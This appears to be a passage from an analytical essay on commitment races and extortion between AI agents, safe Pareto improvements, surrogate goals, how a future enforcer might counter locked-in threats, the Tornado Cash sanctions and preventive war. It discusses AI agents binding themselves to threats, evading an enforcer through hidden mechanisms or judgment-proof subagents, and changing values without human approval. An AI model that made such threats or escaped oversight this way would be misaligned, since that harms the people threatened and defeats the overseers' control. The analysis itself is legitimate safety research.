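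X would like to retreat only from rivals who committed in ignorance, and to stand firm against those who are exploiting its flexibility. The two are hard to tell apart, because any rival has an incentive to claim ignorance. A compulsory waiting period, in which announced commitments are visible but not yet binding, would deal with the delay more directly, but nobody can impose one before the enforcer exists.

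### Would smarter agents avoid the race?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI and decision theory, replied to Kokotajlo that agents get into commitment races only if they respond foolishly to committed opponents. In his example, two people must agree on how to split $10 or get nothing. If the other person insists on keeping $6 and Yudkowsky thinks $5 is fair, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so they would have done better to ask for $5. Committing earlier doesn't help them, because he responds the same way no matter when the demand was made.

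The policy works in the running example too, where B can make the threat unprofitable by paying with a probability just below 0.2. But as with a policy of ignoring proofs, B does badly if A has bound itself anyway. B then expects to lose about 88, more than twice the 40 it would lose by paying. Anthony DiGiovanni, who works on safe Pareto improvements, argued that the policy deters an opponent that responds to incentives, but an opponent may have adopted a fixed rule because it reasoned that any willingness to compromise would weaken its bargaining power. Its later behaviour looks foolish but follows from a choice that made sense at the time. Kokotajlo agreed that an agent who never gives in can't be exploited but can still be badly hurt.

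Others hope that updatelessness can prevent this race. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning the facts, even when the facts make another action look better. Such an agent has no need to avoid information. In a game of Chicken, for example, learning that the other driver has thrown out the steering wheel does not force it to swerve. If rivals can predict this, they have less reason to throw out their wheels. Kokotajlo sees updatelessness as part of the problem, because adopting it amounts to making many commitments at once, which gives agents an incentive to adopt it as early as possible.

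Martín Soto argues that updatelessness does not solve the basic problem. An updateless agent does whatever looked best according to its starting beliefs. It has to fix those beliefs long before it knows enough to commit to anything forever, and they will leave out a lot, particularly about a world full of other complicated agents. If it keeps learning and revising, it makes better decisions, but others can also coerce it.

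The policy an agent chooses in advance may not be peaceful either. In the running example, an agent in A's position gains on average by binding itself if B pays often enough. Giving up that gain would protect the agent when it is in B's position only if its own restraint is correlated with the restraint of others. If others choose independently, the best advance policy still includes making threats when the agent is strong.

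The most optimistic reply is *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.) The post argues that agents don't need to hurry. An agent can think for as long as it likes, provided it doesn't look at its rivals' commitments until it has made its own. It can also choose a commitment under which small mistakes lose it little. For example, two agents dividing a pie might each claim 51%, destroy whatever the other takes beyond 49%, and then destroy a further half point of the other's share for every point by which their own share falls short of 51%. Each ends up with 47%. Without the extra half point, an agent could claim 70% at no risk, in the hope of meeting someone who asks for only 30%.

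If both sides demand 60%, the same rule leaves each with 20%, and if both demand two-thirds or more, it leaves them with nothing. So the scheme works if superintelligent agents guess fairly accurately what share the other considers fair, which the author expects them to do.

Within days, the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent using this scheme might as well make an exception for anyone who committed before they could have known about the exception, and yield to them. Yielding avoids a fight, and it can't have encouraged them to commit, since they didn't know about it. But if agents generally add this exception, those who commit early and in ignorance win again. The author now claims only that the scheme may stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

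Even if superintelligent agents could solve the problem, less capable ones may have to face it first. Kokotajlo thinks agents worthy of being called rational will probably handle these situations gracefully, but he is not confident that the systems people actually build will. An early AI system might pick up crude ideas about game theory from its designers or training data and make binding commitments before it can improve on those ideas. Skill at science or ordinary cooperation doesn't guarantee skill at handling commitments. The decision theorist Wei Dai, who has worked on the problem since 2009, doubts there is a neat solution even in theory, and points out that AI systems that learn from humans may inherit our habit of giving in to bluffs.

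Kokotajlo is still optimistic overall, because few agents are pure consequentialists and because threatening agents that resist threats wastes resources and makes enemies. He also notes that most people would probably pay a ransom for a relative, yet kidnapping is uncommon in most countries because governments suppress it. He expects AI systems to squabble, perhaps fight a little, and eventually set up something like a government. This is a reason for hope about the long run, but the enforcer would arrive only after the agents with the most to gain from committing first have had their chance.

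### Safe Pareto improvements, and why they have to come early

DiGiovanni suggests leaving the question of how to bargain to smarter AI systems later, and making sure in the meantime that failed bargaining does less damage. Safe Pareto improvements are meant to limit that damage. They are changes in how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair. They make the same demands as before, but replace the worst outcomes with less destructive ones.

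In one version, X and Y keep their demands of 60%, but agree in advance that if they can't settle, they will simulate the war and accept the simulation's result. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes another agreement, between an agent that demands 50% and one that demands 80% and would set off a doomsday device if refused. They agree that if talks fail, each may try to seize power, but without the device. In 2024, DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, agents will each choose an arrangement that leaves no one worse off than if they had fully conceded to the other side. In the 60% example, this would guarantee both X and Y at least the equivalent of 40%. The assumptions include that agents commit independently, and that none of them expects others to bargain harder against those who use such arrangements. The Center on Long-Term Risk is still studying how much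 the result depends on these assumptions.

Surrogate goals are designed to redirect threats. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice, who fears death threats, changes her values so that she also strongly wants to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. A threatener can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. If Alice refuses and the threatener goes ahead, the sphere gets made but Alice lives. The sphere has to be something that would almost never exist otherwise, so that the new goal doesn't distract her from her other goals.

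In the running example, B pays with probability 0.3 and expects to lose 82, of which 70 comes from the harm itself and 12 from paying. If A threatens a surrogate instead, and B is just as likely to pay, B's original goals lose only the 12. A's expected gain is still 5 if it loses 10 by harming the surrogate, and slightly more if it loses a little less, which gives A a reason to switch. B must stay as likely to pay, because if it takes threats to the surrogate less seriously, A will go back to threatening what B really cares about. The experiments on language models described in the previous section tried to produce this equal treatment. Baumann also thinks the surrogate is safer if it doesn't make threateners worse off, since they might otherwise punish B for adopting it.

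Hasty commitments can rule these arrangements out. A mechanism set to destroy one particular thing unless 40 arrives won't switch to a surrogate that B adopts later. A subagent with fixed instructions to fight can't accept the result of a simulated war instead. Well-meant precautions could have the same effect. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. The developers could avoid this problem by letting the AI adopt a surrogate goal when it can't consult a human.

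An agent can also undermine others' incentive to take part in a simulated war by demanding more than it would if it expected a real one. For example, an AI that would otherwise demand 50% may demand 60%. Others will anticipate this and refuse to take part. It is an open question how they would test for it. They might check only whether the AI's demands depend on their taking part, or also whether it would have demanded less had it known in advance that they would refuse.

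This is why surrogate goals arguably have to come before any other bargaining commitment. Suppose B plans to adopt the sphere next year, but decides today how it will respond to threats from then on. B doesn't yet care about the sphere, so it may as well resolve never to give in to threats against it. Once A learns that such threats are useless, it has no reason to stop threatening the original target. If B adopts the goal first, it will already care about the sphere when it decides, and will be about as willing to give in as it was before adopting the goal. Baumann gives another reason to adopt the goal first. If B vows never to give in and threateners punish it for the vow, they will harm the sphere instead of the original target.

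Credibility also depends on timing. Once B really cares about the sphere, it has a reason to hide this, because anyone who knows can use the sphere to threaten B. Baumann concludes that it is easier to announce the change before making it, though he hopes threateners will eventually be able to check an AI's values by simulating it.

In the scenario from the first section, A set up its mechanism in year 1. A surrogate goal that B adopts in year 3 does not change that mechanism, which will still destroy the original target if B refuses. The surrogate goal could still work against C, which binds itself in year 4 and can choose what to threaten.

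## Why a later ban may not stop an earlier threat

A penalty works by changing what someone chooses to do. Suppose the enforcer already exists and fines every threatener 60. An agent that demands 40 from B and gets it ends up 20 worse off than if it had made no threat. If B refuses and the agent carries out the harm at a cost of 10, the agent loses 70. The fine can work even if the enforcer misses many threats. If B always pays, the threat is worth 40 to the agent before any fine, so the enforcer has to catch more than two threats in three. If B pays with a probability of 0.3, the threat is worth only 5 on average, and catching one in ten is enough. *Research priorities for preventing threats*, a list of open questions, suggests that the law is plausibly the main reason extortion isn't more common today.

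A set up its mechanism in year 1 and kept no way to recall it. When the enforcer announces the fine in year 5, it can take 60 from A, but B must still choose between losing 40 and losing 100, and the mechanism will still fire at the end of year 6 if no payment has arrived. The argument is that locked-in threats are immune to a later ban because penalties work by influencing choices, and A made its last choice before there was any penalty.

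The argument applies to some kinds of binding more than others. If A is tied only by a deposit, as in the earlier blockchain example, a fine of just over 5 for the harm is enough to undo the binding. A subagent that wants to keep its money will also respond to a fine, but one that cares only about its instructions won't. Only a mechanism that acts without anyone deciding anything is completely beyond the influence of a later ban.

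A may also be lying about having no way back. As *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out, an automatic device still has an intelligent agent behind it, and that agent may have arranged a hidden escape. So the enforcer has a reason to announce a penalty for the harm even when A swears it can't prevent that harm. If A kept a secret off switch, a fine of 60 would give it a good reason to use the switch.

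### What the enforcer can do at each moment

Of the four acts that a ban could target, binding has already happened when the enforcer takes power. The enforcer can punish A for it, though whether it should is a separate question. But a fine that A owes regardless of what happens to B gives A no reason to help dismantle the mechanism, so bargaining may work better.

Keeping the mechanism in force is an act that continues into year 5. If A holds a key that can turn the mechanism off, the enforcer can fine A for every month that A doesn't use it. If A has no key, the enforcer can try to disable the mechanism or wait for it to stop working. The enforcer can make it fail sooner by forbidding others to supply it with electricity, parts or computing power. This is dangerous if the mechanism fires when it loses power or stops receiving a signal. The enforcer might then have to pay to keep it powered.

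Waiting doesn't help much against a deadline two years away, but many threats have no deadline. Suppose a device will destroy what B values if B ever builds a certain weapon, and B loses 4 a year by going without the weapon. If the device has a 20% chance of breaking down each year, B loses 20 on average before it fails, which is half of what A demands in the running example. This assumes B can tell when the device breaks. If it can't, it will keep going without the weapon for as long as it believes the device works.

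The enforcer can protect the target before the mechanism carries out the harm, for example by copying a threatened archive or guarding a threatened building. Even partial protection can be enough. If it cuts B's possible loss from 100 to 30, B does better to refuse than to pay. Protection is much harder when the threat is to create something terrible, because there is nothing to move or guard, and the enforcer has to find whatever would create it.

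A well-meant ban can do the most damage when it blocks payments. *Research priorities for preventing threats* asks whether someone could check, before a transfer goes through, that the payer is not a victim of extortion. This is a good idea for new threats, because a threatener who expects the check gains nothing. But A's mechanism is already running, so blocking B's payment only adds to B's loss. The paper also suggests that agents who predict each other perfectly might never carry out threats, because the threatener would foresee either a payment or a refusal that made the threat pointless. A sudden ban on payments upsets such predictions, because A built its mechanism expecting B to pay, and B would have paid without the ban.

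The enforcer would do better to let the payment through, wait for the mechanism to stand down, and then take the 40 from A and return it to B. The literature on threats doesn't seem to discuss this, but it works because the mechanism checks only whether the money has arrived. It fails if A designed the mechanism to keep monitoring the account, or if A sends the money somewhere the enforcer can't follow. Some concessions, such as a secret or a vote against creating the enforcer, can't be returned. The enforcer could still compensate B out of A's other property.

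### Trying to disable the mechanism

Suppose B has not yet paid, and a failed attempt to disable the mechanism would trigger it. If the attempt fails with probability *f*, B's expected loss from it is 100*f*. Paying would cost B 40, so trying is better only if *f* is below 0.4. If a failed attempt wouldn't trigger the mechanism, the enforcer should try first and let B pay if the attempt fails.

The limit of 0.4 is the demand divided by the harm, and it moves when the circumstances change:

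| Situation | Trying is better if the chance of failure is below |
| --- | --- |
| B will pay 40 | 0.4 |
| B will pay with probability 0.3 | 0.82 |
| B will pay, and the enforcer can recover the money three times in four | 0.1 |
| B will pay, and a shield limits the harm to 50 | 0.8 |
| A demands only 5 | 0.05 |
| The harm would cost B 4,000 | 0.01 |

The last two rows are the worrying ones. A threatener who demands little and threatens great harm is well protected, because almost any risk that tampering will fail makes giving in look better. Threats to create something terrible probably belong here, since carrying them out can cause huge losses with few resources. A can deter the enforcer with an imperfect mechanism, as long as tampering with it is risky enough.

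A can raise the risk by backing one threat with several mechanisms. If the enforcer has a 10% chance of failing against each of five, it has a 41% chance of failing against at least one, just above the limit. The enforcer can lower the risk by studying the mechanism before it acts. Suppose an attempt today has a 50% chance of failing, a year of study would cut this to 20%, and the mechanism has a 5% chance of going off by accident during that year. B's average loss is then 50 if the enforcer acts now and about 24 if it studies first.

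These sums include only B's losses in this case. Letting B pay also shows other threateners that a good enough mechanism can defeat the enforcer, so the enforcer may be right to accept a somewhat higher risk than the table suggests. If it gave A's gain the same weight as B's loss, it would never take the risk, because B's payment would only transfer the 40 to A. But an authority created to ban threats has little reason to count A's gain.

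### When the maker has changed or gone

By year 5, the agent that set up the mechanism may no longer exist in the same form. An AI system can rewrite its goals, hand its affairs to a successor or delete itself, and a company can dissolve. It may then be unclear whom the enforcer should hold responsible.

If the aim is to stop the harm, it makes sense to fine a successor that can still stop it, even if that successor had no part in the original threat. Fining a successor that can't stop the harm achieves nothing, and the enforcer should treat a successor that will carry out the harm regardless of any fine as part of the mechanism.

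To discourage future threats, a penalty has to fall on something the threat's maker, A, cares about when it binds itself. If A cares about its successor as much as about itself, fining the successor deters A as well as fining A would. But A could give one subagent just enough money to carry out the threat and then shut itself down, leaving nothing worth taking. Lawyers call a defendant with nothing to take "judgment-proof". People rarely want to be judgment-proof, but an AI system that cares only about an outcome in the world might not mind.

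Questions of identity could also be very awkward. If A has ten copies and one made the threat, it isn't obvious that the other nine are guilty, although they might have done the same. The enforcer could avoid some of this by making liability follow the property, so that whoever ends up with B's 40, or with what A owned in year 1, owes the fine or the compensation. Company law does something similar, since a firm that merges with another usually takes on its debts. This rule doesn't help if A wanted something other than money and spent all it had. The enforcer can then hold liable only those who directed or helped A, such as its developer or the state it worked for.

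### Tornado Cash

The United States has already tried to ban code that nobody could change. Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts, mainly on the Ethereum blockchain, that hides who paid whom. Users deposit fixed amounts in a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new address by proving they made one of the deposits, without revealing which. Its makers bound themselves much as A did, though not to a threat. In 2020 they gave up control in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, which made at least twenty of the contracts permanently unchangeable.

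In August 2022 the US Treasury's sanctions office banned Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had laundered more than $7 billion through it. Six users sued and lost at first, but a federal appeals court ruled for them in November 2024. In *Van Loon v. TREA*, Judge Don Willett (2024) explained that the sanctions law covers "property", meaning something a person can own, and that no one can own a program that no one can control or keep others from using. The lower court had compared the Tornado Cash contracts to a vending machine. Willett replied that the owner of a vending machine can unplug it, but the makers of Tornado Cash and the Treasury were both "powerless to stop" the contracts. The North Korean hackers could withdraw their money even under the sanctions.

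The ruling depended on the wording of a 1977 law, which Willett invited Congress to update. A new law could cover code without an owner, but it wouldn't make the code easier to stop. Willett also noted that the developers could still disconnect the parts of the system they had kept the power to change.

The Treasury lifted the sanctions on 21 March 2025, presenting this as its own decision after reviewing "novel legal and policy issues" (Steptoe, *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*). The users also wanted a court judgment, and in April a Texas judge permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing the old sanctions (Law360, *Joseph Van Loon et al v. Department of the Treasury et al*, 2025).

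The government could still pursue the developers. The Treasury kept one, Roman Semenov, on its sanctions list, according to DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*. In August 2025 a jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on two more serious charges, money laundering and breaking the sanctions. Prosecutors allege in the sanctions charge that he kept operating Tornado Cash after August 2022, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*. This charge therefore concerns what Storm allegedly did after the ban, rather than the irreversible step in 2020. The judge has set a retrial for 26 April 2027, and by August 2026 had not decided whether to overturn the existing conviction, according to cvj.ch's *Tornado Cash*.

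The code kept running after the ban, but people used it much less. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) tracked deposits and withdrawals on three blockchains. Both fell by more than 90% within a month and had not recovered by June 2025, three months after the Treasury lifted the sanctions. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, measured a smaller fall of about 72%. It also found that every pool except the largest later held more than it had before the ban.

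The two studies are hard to reconcile on how much money stayed. Cristodaro and colleagues report that the Ethereum pools, which once held over 200,000 ether (Ethereum's currency), lost more than two-thirds of it within 18 months. But the paper's deposit and withdrawal counts imply that about 148,000 ether remained in June 2025. Either the loss was smaller or much of the money came back.

The drop in use is weak evidence about whether a ban would stop a threat, because a mixer needs many users and a mechanism built to destroy something needs none. A mixer hides each user among the others, so a ban that frightens people away damages it even if its code is intact.

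Whether a ban stops a smart contract depends partly on the people who run the blockchain, because a contract does nothing until someone sends it a message and someone else adds that message to the ledger. When the US sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, the group of miners that had processed the most Tornado Cash transactions stopped processing them at once, according to *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022), but 487 addresses still deposited about 47,000 ether, worth about $63 million, by 1 October. *SoK* (2022), a survey of research on how blockchains order transactions, found that sanctioned transactions typically waited 15 seconds instead of 9.

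Specialist firms called builders now assemble most of Ethereum's blocks, the batches of transactions that make up its ledger. Brownworth and colleagues found that the share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions generally rose after the ban. But when a court sided with the Treasury in August 2023, some large builders began to leave these transactions out, and two builders then produced more than half of the blocks that still included them. Money doesn't seem to explain why some builders kept including them, since blocks with Tornado Cash transactions paid lower fees. An enforcer able to compel those two firms could have made Tornado Cash much harder to use.

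The enforcer could remove A's reason to carry out the harm by stopping any proof from reaching the contract. Suppose A's deposit of 15 stays locked until A proves to the contract that it has either received the 40 or carried out the harm. If no proof can reach the contract, A loses the 15 whatever it does, and carrying out the harm would cost it another 10 and gain it nothing.

### How immunity weakens

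Tornado Cash's makers could not switch it off, but it still depended on other people, whom a government could pressure. Most mechanisms probably depend on similar support, such as a power supply, a network connection or a sensor that someone has to maintain. The longer a mechanism has to last, the more support it needs and the more chances the enforcer has to interfere. Interfering protects B only if the mechanism does nothing when its support fails. A well-informed A would build one that carries out the threat when support fails, though an ordinary power cut would then trigger it too.

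Immunity also weakens as the enforcer gets further ahead of A in technology. An enforcer created by two roughly equal rivals may have no better engineers than A, and may not dare to tamper with A's mechanism. If the first project to build AGI could disarm other countries' militaries without bloodshed, it could probably disable most of the mechanisms those countries had built. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* warns that simple devices may be less reliable than they look when the agents around them differ greatly in ability, even if their makers were sincere. Weaknesses that A can't imagine could make its mechanism fail, or harm B by setting it off by mistake.

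A large lead also helps before the enforcer arrives, because B may refuse to pay if it expects the enforcer to disable the mechanism in time. B might similarly wait for a release clause to end the threat. In either case, A can respond with an earlier deadline.

A could try to hide the mechanism from the enforcer, but A also has to convince B that it exists, and B can pass any evidence on to the enforcer. The most convincing threats will therefore often be the easiest to disable. A could avoid this trade-off by proving that it is bound without revealing how or where, for example with a sealed processor that certifies the code it runs. B would learn little from this proof about whether the code is connected to anything dangerous, though a frightened victim may take the threat seriously anyway.

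Even an enforcer with a big lead may not stop a threat if the threatened harm is very large compared with the demand. In the running example, an enforcer that disables A's mechanism 95% of the time should be reliable enough, since it could fail up to 40% of the time and still defeat the threat. But if the same mechanism threatened a loss of 4,000, a 5% chance of failure would give B an expected loss of 200, five times what A is demanding.

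## Whether expecting an enforcer makes threats come sooner

A ban may not stop a threat that is already binding, so an agent that expects a ban has a reason to commit to its threat before the ban starts. But an agent that hurries makes more mistakes, and the enforcer might punish early threats once it takes power. Nobody seems to have published a model of this choice, so the simple one below uses invented numbers for illustration.

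Suppose A can get 40 by threatening B. If A binds itself now, it expects to lose 15 through mistakes, such as building the mechanism badly or misjudging B. If it waits and prepares, it expects to lose only 2. In the meantime, an enforcer arrives with probability *p*. It blocks new threats, and if A has already made one, it fines A 60 with probability *r*. If A binds itself now, B pays the 40 before the enforcer arrives.

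By binding itself now, A gains 25 − 60*pr* on average. If A waits, it can make the threat only if no enforcer has arrived, so it gains 38(1 − *p*). A therefore binds itself now when

25 − 60*pr* > 38(1 − *p*)

With no enforcer in prospect, *p* is 0 and A does better to wait. Otherwise the answer depends on how likely A thinks a fine is:

| Chance that the enforcer fines an old threat (*r*) | A hurries if the chance of an enforcer (*p*) is above |
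| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 | 0.93 |
| 0.42 or more | A never hurries |

If *r* is above 0.42, the average fine is larger than the 25 that A would gain by hurrying, so A waits even if the enforcer is certain to come. Expecting a ban therefore makes A threaten sooner if A thinks the enforcer will spare old threats, but not if a fine is likely enough. A fine can also delay agents that would have rushed without any ban, as the case of several threateners below shows. This leaves open how an enforcer that doesn't exist yet could convince A that *r* is high.

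If A expects no fine, a higher chance of an enforcer can lead to more threats. At *p* = 0.3, A waits, with a 30% chance of never getting to make the threat. At *p* = 0.4, A makes the threat immediately. B is then worse off than if the enforcer had seemed less likely, and B also faces a mechanism that A built in a hurry.

The size of the fine matters too. If the enforcer only made A return the 40, *r* would have to be above 0.625 to stop A from hurrying. The model also assumes that B always pays. If B pays with probability 0.5 or less, A gains nothing by hurrying even without a fine, because the 15 lost to mistakes is at least as large as the average gain. The rush is therefore mainly a problem with threats that victims are likely to give in to.

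### An unknown arrival date

A will often have more than two moments to choose from, and it won't know when the enforcer is coming. Suppose its expected loss from mistakes is 15 if it binds itself in year 1, and falls to 10, 6, 3 and finally 2 in year 5. The enforcer is certain to arrive eventually, with the same chance each year, and A doesn't care whether it pays a fine sooner or later. A then does best to bind itself in these years:

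| Chance of arrival each year | No fine | Fine with 25% chance | Fine with 50% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | Year 4 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
| 10% | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
| 20% | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 4 |

When the enforcer's arrival date is uncertain, the timing of the threat changes gradually instead of at a single threshold. Each rise in the yearly chance of arrival brings the threat forward a little, and each rise in the chance of a fine delays it. If the chance of a fine is above about 0.63, A never makes the threat, because even a well-prepared threat would lose money on average.

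If A knew that the enforcer would arrive at the start of year 5 and would spare old threats, it would wait until year 4, when it would lose only 3 to mistakes. A published date could therefore lead to many well-prepared threats just before it, while a vague expectation leads to earlier and more careless ones. The next section covers some evidence on this from earlier bans.

### Several threateners

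Suppose other agents also want to threaten B, and only the first to do so gets anything. If waiting gives a rival a 20% chance of beating A, then with no fine A hurries when *p* is above 0.18 instead of 0.34. If that chance is 50%, waiting is worth at most 19, so A hurries even if no enforcer is coming. A credible ban can slow this commitment race, which was described earlier. With the same 50% chance of being beaten, a 0.75 chance of a fine makes A wait once *p* is above 0.23.

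Two rivals may also bind themselves at the same moment to threats against a victim who can pay only one of them, and then at least one mechanism carries out the harm. The prospect of such a disaster may not make everyone more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason for this doubt in a model that compares the race to build AGI with a nuclear standoff. In the nuclear case, a power should strike first only if the prize is worth more than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*, where *π* is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, *D* is the damage from nuclear war and *I* is the up-front cost. If *π* is 0.5 and *I* is 10, the prize has to be worth more than 120 when *D* is 100, and more than 1,020 when *D* is 1,000. So the worse a nuclear war would be, the more cautious both sides are.

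In the paper's model of the AGI race, *D* has no effect on when a player acts, because waiting doesn't make a catastrophe any less likely. The same could be true of threats. If A expects its rivals to start a ruinous conflict whatever A does, the prospect of ruin gives A little reason to hold back. This depends on A's restraint not influencing its rivals, which is least plausible when there are only a few players and they can watch each other.

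### A threatener who hopes to become the enforcer

An agent that expects to run the enforcer has little reason to fear its fines. Suppose the enforcer will fine old threats with probability 0.5, which is enough to stop A from hurrying. If A has an even chance of becoming the enforcer, its chance of being fined for an old threat drops to 0.25, and A hurries when *p* is above 0.57.

But A may also have less reason to hurry, since it could take the 40 from B once it was in charge. If A counts on doing this, it never hurries in this example. A has the strongest reason to make early threats when they help it gain power, for instance by deterring rivals from sabotaging its AI project.

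A's rivals stand to lose much more than the chance to make threats, because A could use its power to take whatever it wanted. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers this problem from the side of a leading country, mainly the United States. According to the paper, rivals might risk nuclear war to stop a country from gaining powerful AI first, even though it is deeply uncertain whether such AI would let that country dominate. The proposed remedies include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern AI systems' behaviour, using hardware to block certain capabilities, and changing the institutions that would control the systems. If promises like these were credible, a future enforcer could also use them to convince others that it would apply the ban to its own past threats.

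### Victims who bind themselves early

B can try to make itself immune to threats, for example by binding itself to refuse them. If there is a 20% chance that B will do this before A is ready, A is in the same position as if a rival had a 20% chance of beating it to the prize, so it hurries when *p* is above 0.18. B's preparations can therefore make A threaten sooner if A expects them and B takes a long time to finish.

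Expecting an enforcer can also lead B to prepare too little. If the enforcer will spare old threats, B has the most reason to prepare when the enforcer looks most likely to come, because A will then make its threat now instead of waiting until next year. At *p* = 0.8, B will lose 40 to that threat. But B might not prepare if it considers only the 20% chance of facing a threat next year, which gives an expected loss of 8.

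As in any commitment race, each side may bind itself without knowing that the other has done so. At *p* = 0.8 and with no fine, A does better by hurrying if it thinks the chance that B has secretly bound itself is below 0.41. If that chance is 0.3, A gains 10 on average by going ahead and 5 by waiting to find out, so it goes ahead. There is then a 30% chance that A carries out the harm and B loses 100. B can reduce this risk by making its refusal public as soon as it is binding.

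Some victims will bind themselves to a counterthreat instead. A ban on all threats would cover counterthreats too, so these victims have the same incentive as A to lock theirs in before the enforcer arrives. A simple policy of refusing to pay doesn't have this problem, since it threatens nobody.

### Acting before power shifts

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in the causes of war. War destroys things, so two states that agree about who would win should both prefer to divide the prize accordingly without fighting. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), argued that they may still fight if neither can trust the other to keep to a deal. His example is two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can credibly promise not to, because there is no sheriff to enforce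 the promise.

Preventive war is the most relevant case here. Suppose two states divide something worth 1 a year, and each values next year at 90% of this year, so the whole future is worth 10. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war now, but one is weakening, and its rival's chance will rise to 70% next year. The winner would take everything from then on, and fighting would reduce the weakening state's payoff by 1. If the weakening state fights now, it gets 4 on average. If it keeps the peace, its rival can give it at most everything this year, and will then leave it only 0.2 a year. That is worth 2.8 in total, so the weakening state fights. If the rival's chance were going to rise to only 55%, peace would be worth up to 4.15, and there would be no war.

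Fearon stressed that the weakening state fights because it fears the terms it will have to accept later in peacetime, not necessarily because it expects an attack. The rising state would like to promise lenient terms, but once it is stronger it will have an incentive to break the promise.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism explains several kinds of conflict. He considered two sides who can't commit to how they will divide things in future. Each can use force to lock in a share, but doing so destroys some of what is at stake. If one side is strong only temporarily, its rival can avoid a fight only by offering it at least as much as it could lock in. If power will shift too far and too fast, no credible offer is large enough, and the temporarily strong side uses force before it weakens. In one of Powell's cases, if war destroys 20% of what is at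 stake and both sides are patient, they fight only if the shift is more than 25 percentage points.

A threatener that expects a ban is in the position of Fearon's weakening state. It can take 40 from B today but nothing after the enforcer arrives. Neither Fearon nor Powell discusses this case, but Powell's reasoning suggests why a bargain is hard to reach. At *p* = 0.8 and with no fine, A gains 25 by hurrying and 7.6 by waiting. A would wait if B promised to pay it 22 when the enforcer arrives. B would benefit from making that promise, because its expected loss would fall from 40 to about 26. But once the enforcer arrives, A can no longer threaten anyone, so B has no reason to pay.

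An enforcer that kept such promises on B's behalf would solve this problem, and AI systems built to carry out fixed terms might be able to do this. But the enforcer would also reward agents for not making threats, which would give everyone else a reason to look threatening.

An enforcer that gained power gradually might cause less of a rush than one that appeared overnight, because both sides can still make a credible deal when the shift in power is small. Sudden shifts may be hard to avoid with AI. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to conflict between people and AI systems. He expects AI systems to gain power quickly, partly because their abilities sometimes jump without warning as developers train them with more data and computing power, and partly because they may speed up their own improvement. People would then have reason to distrust any bargain with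 them, and Goldstein suggests capping improvements in AI capabilities.

Historically, these incentives seem rarely to have been enough to start a war on their own. German leaders in 1914 worried about the growth of Russian military power, and Fearon thinks this made them more willing to risk a war. But they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and he concludes that fear of future weakness usually causes war in combination with other factors. Likewise, an approaching ban on threats may mainly prompt threats from agents that were already close to making them.

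There is a little evidence on how language models reason in this situation. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had models play opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. In every game with a rising power and a declining one, models argued for acting before the balance shifted. However, the model playing the rising power in one game noted that its instructions explicitly said the opportunity might not come again. The games show that models understand the argument when the situation suggests it, but they are little evidence of how often models would come up with it themselves or whether they would act on it outside a game.

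### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for threats made before anyone dominates comes from the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a situation called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. In this situation, if one state seems about to build AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals will threaten to sabotage the project. Their options range from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres.

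The stated purpose is deterrence. If every state knows that a bid for dominance will provoke sabotage, no state should attempt one and no attack should be needed. The three say they are describing incentives that states already have and suggesting ways to make the result stable, not advocating strikes. They contrast this with proposals for one country or company to seize control through superintelligence.

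A state could gain from carrying out the sabotage described in MAIM, so MAIM is not quite a threat in the sense used here. Suppose state X would lose 500 if a rival dominated it and 100 from retaliation if it sabotaged the rival's project, and that sabotage would work 60% of the time. X does better to attack if it thinks the project has more than a one in three chance of succeeding. If the rival slows down enough to bring that chance below a third, X has no reason to attack. X's warning is therefore closer to a hard bargain than to extortion, and a ban on threats might not cover it. A warning of a nuclear response is different, because X could lose far more than it would gain by carrying it out.

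Suppose the rival's defences improve, so that next year sabotage will work only 20% of the time. Attacking next year will never be worth 100 to X, however likely the project is to succeed. Like the weakening state, X has to act now or give up the option. Fearon noted that the weakening state would not need to attack early if it could commit itself to fighting later. MAIM can be read as an attempt at such a commitment, in which states promise to sabotage later so that nobody has to do so now, but it works only if they will still be able to sabotage later.

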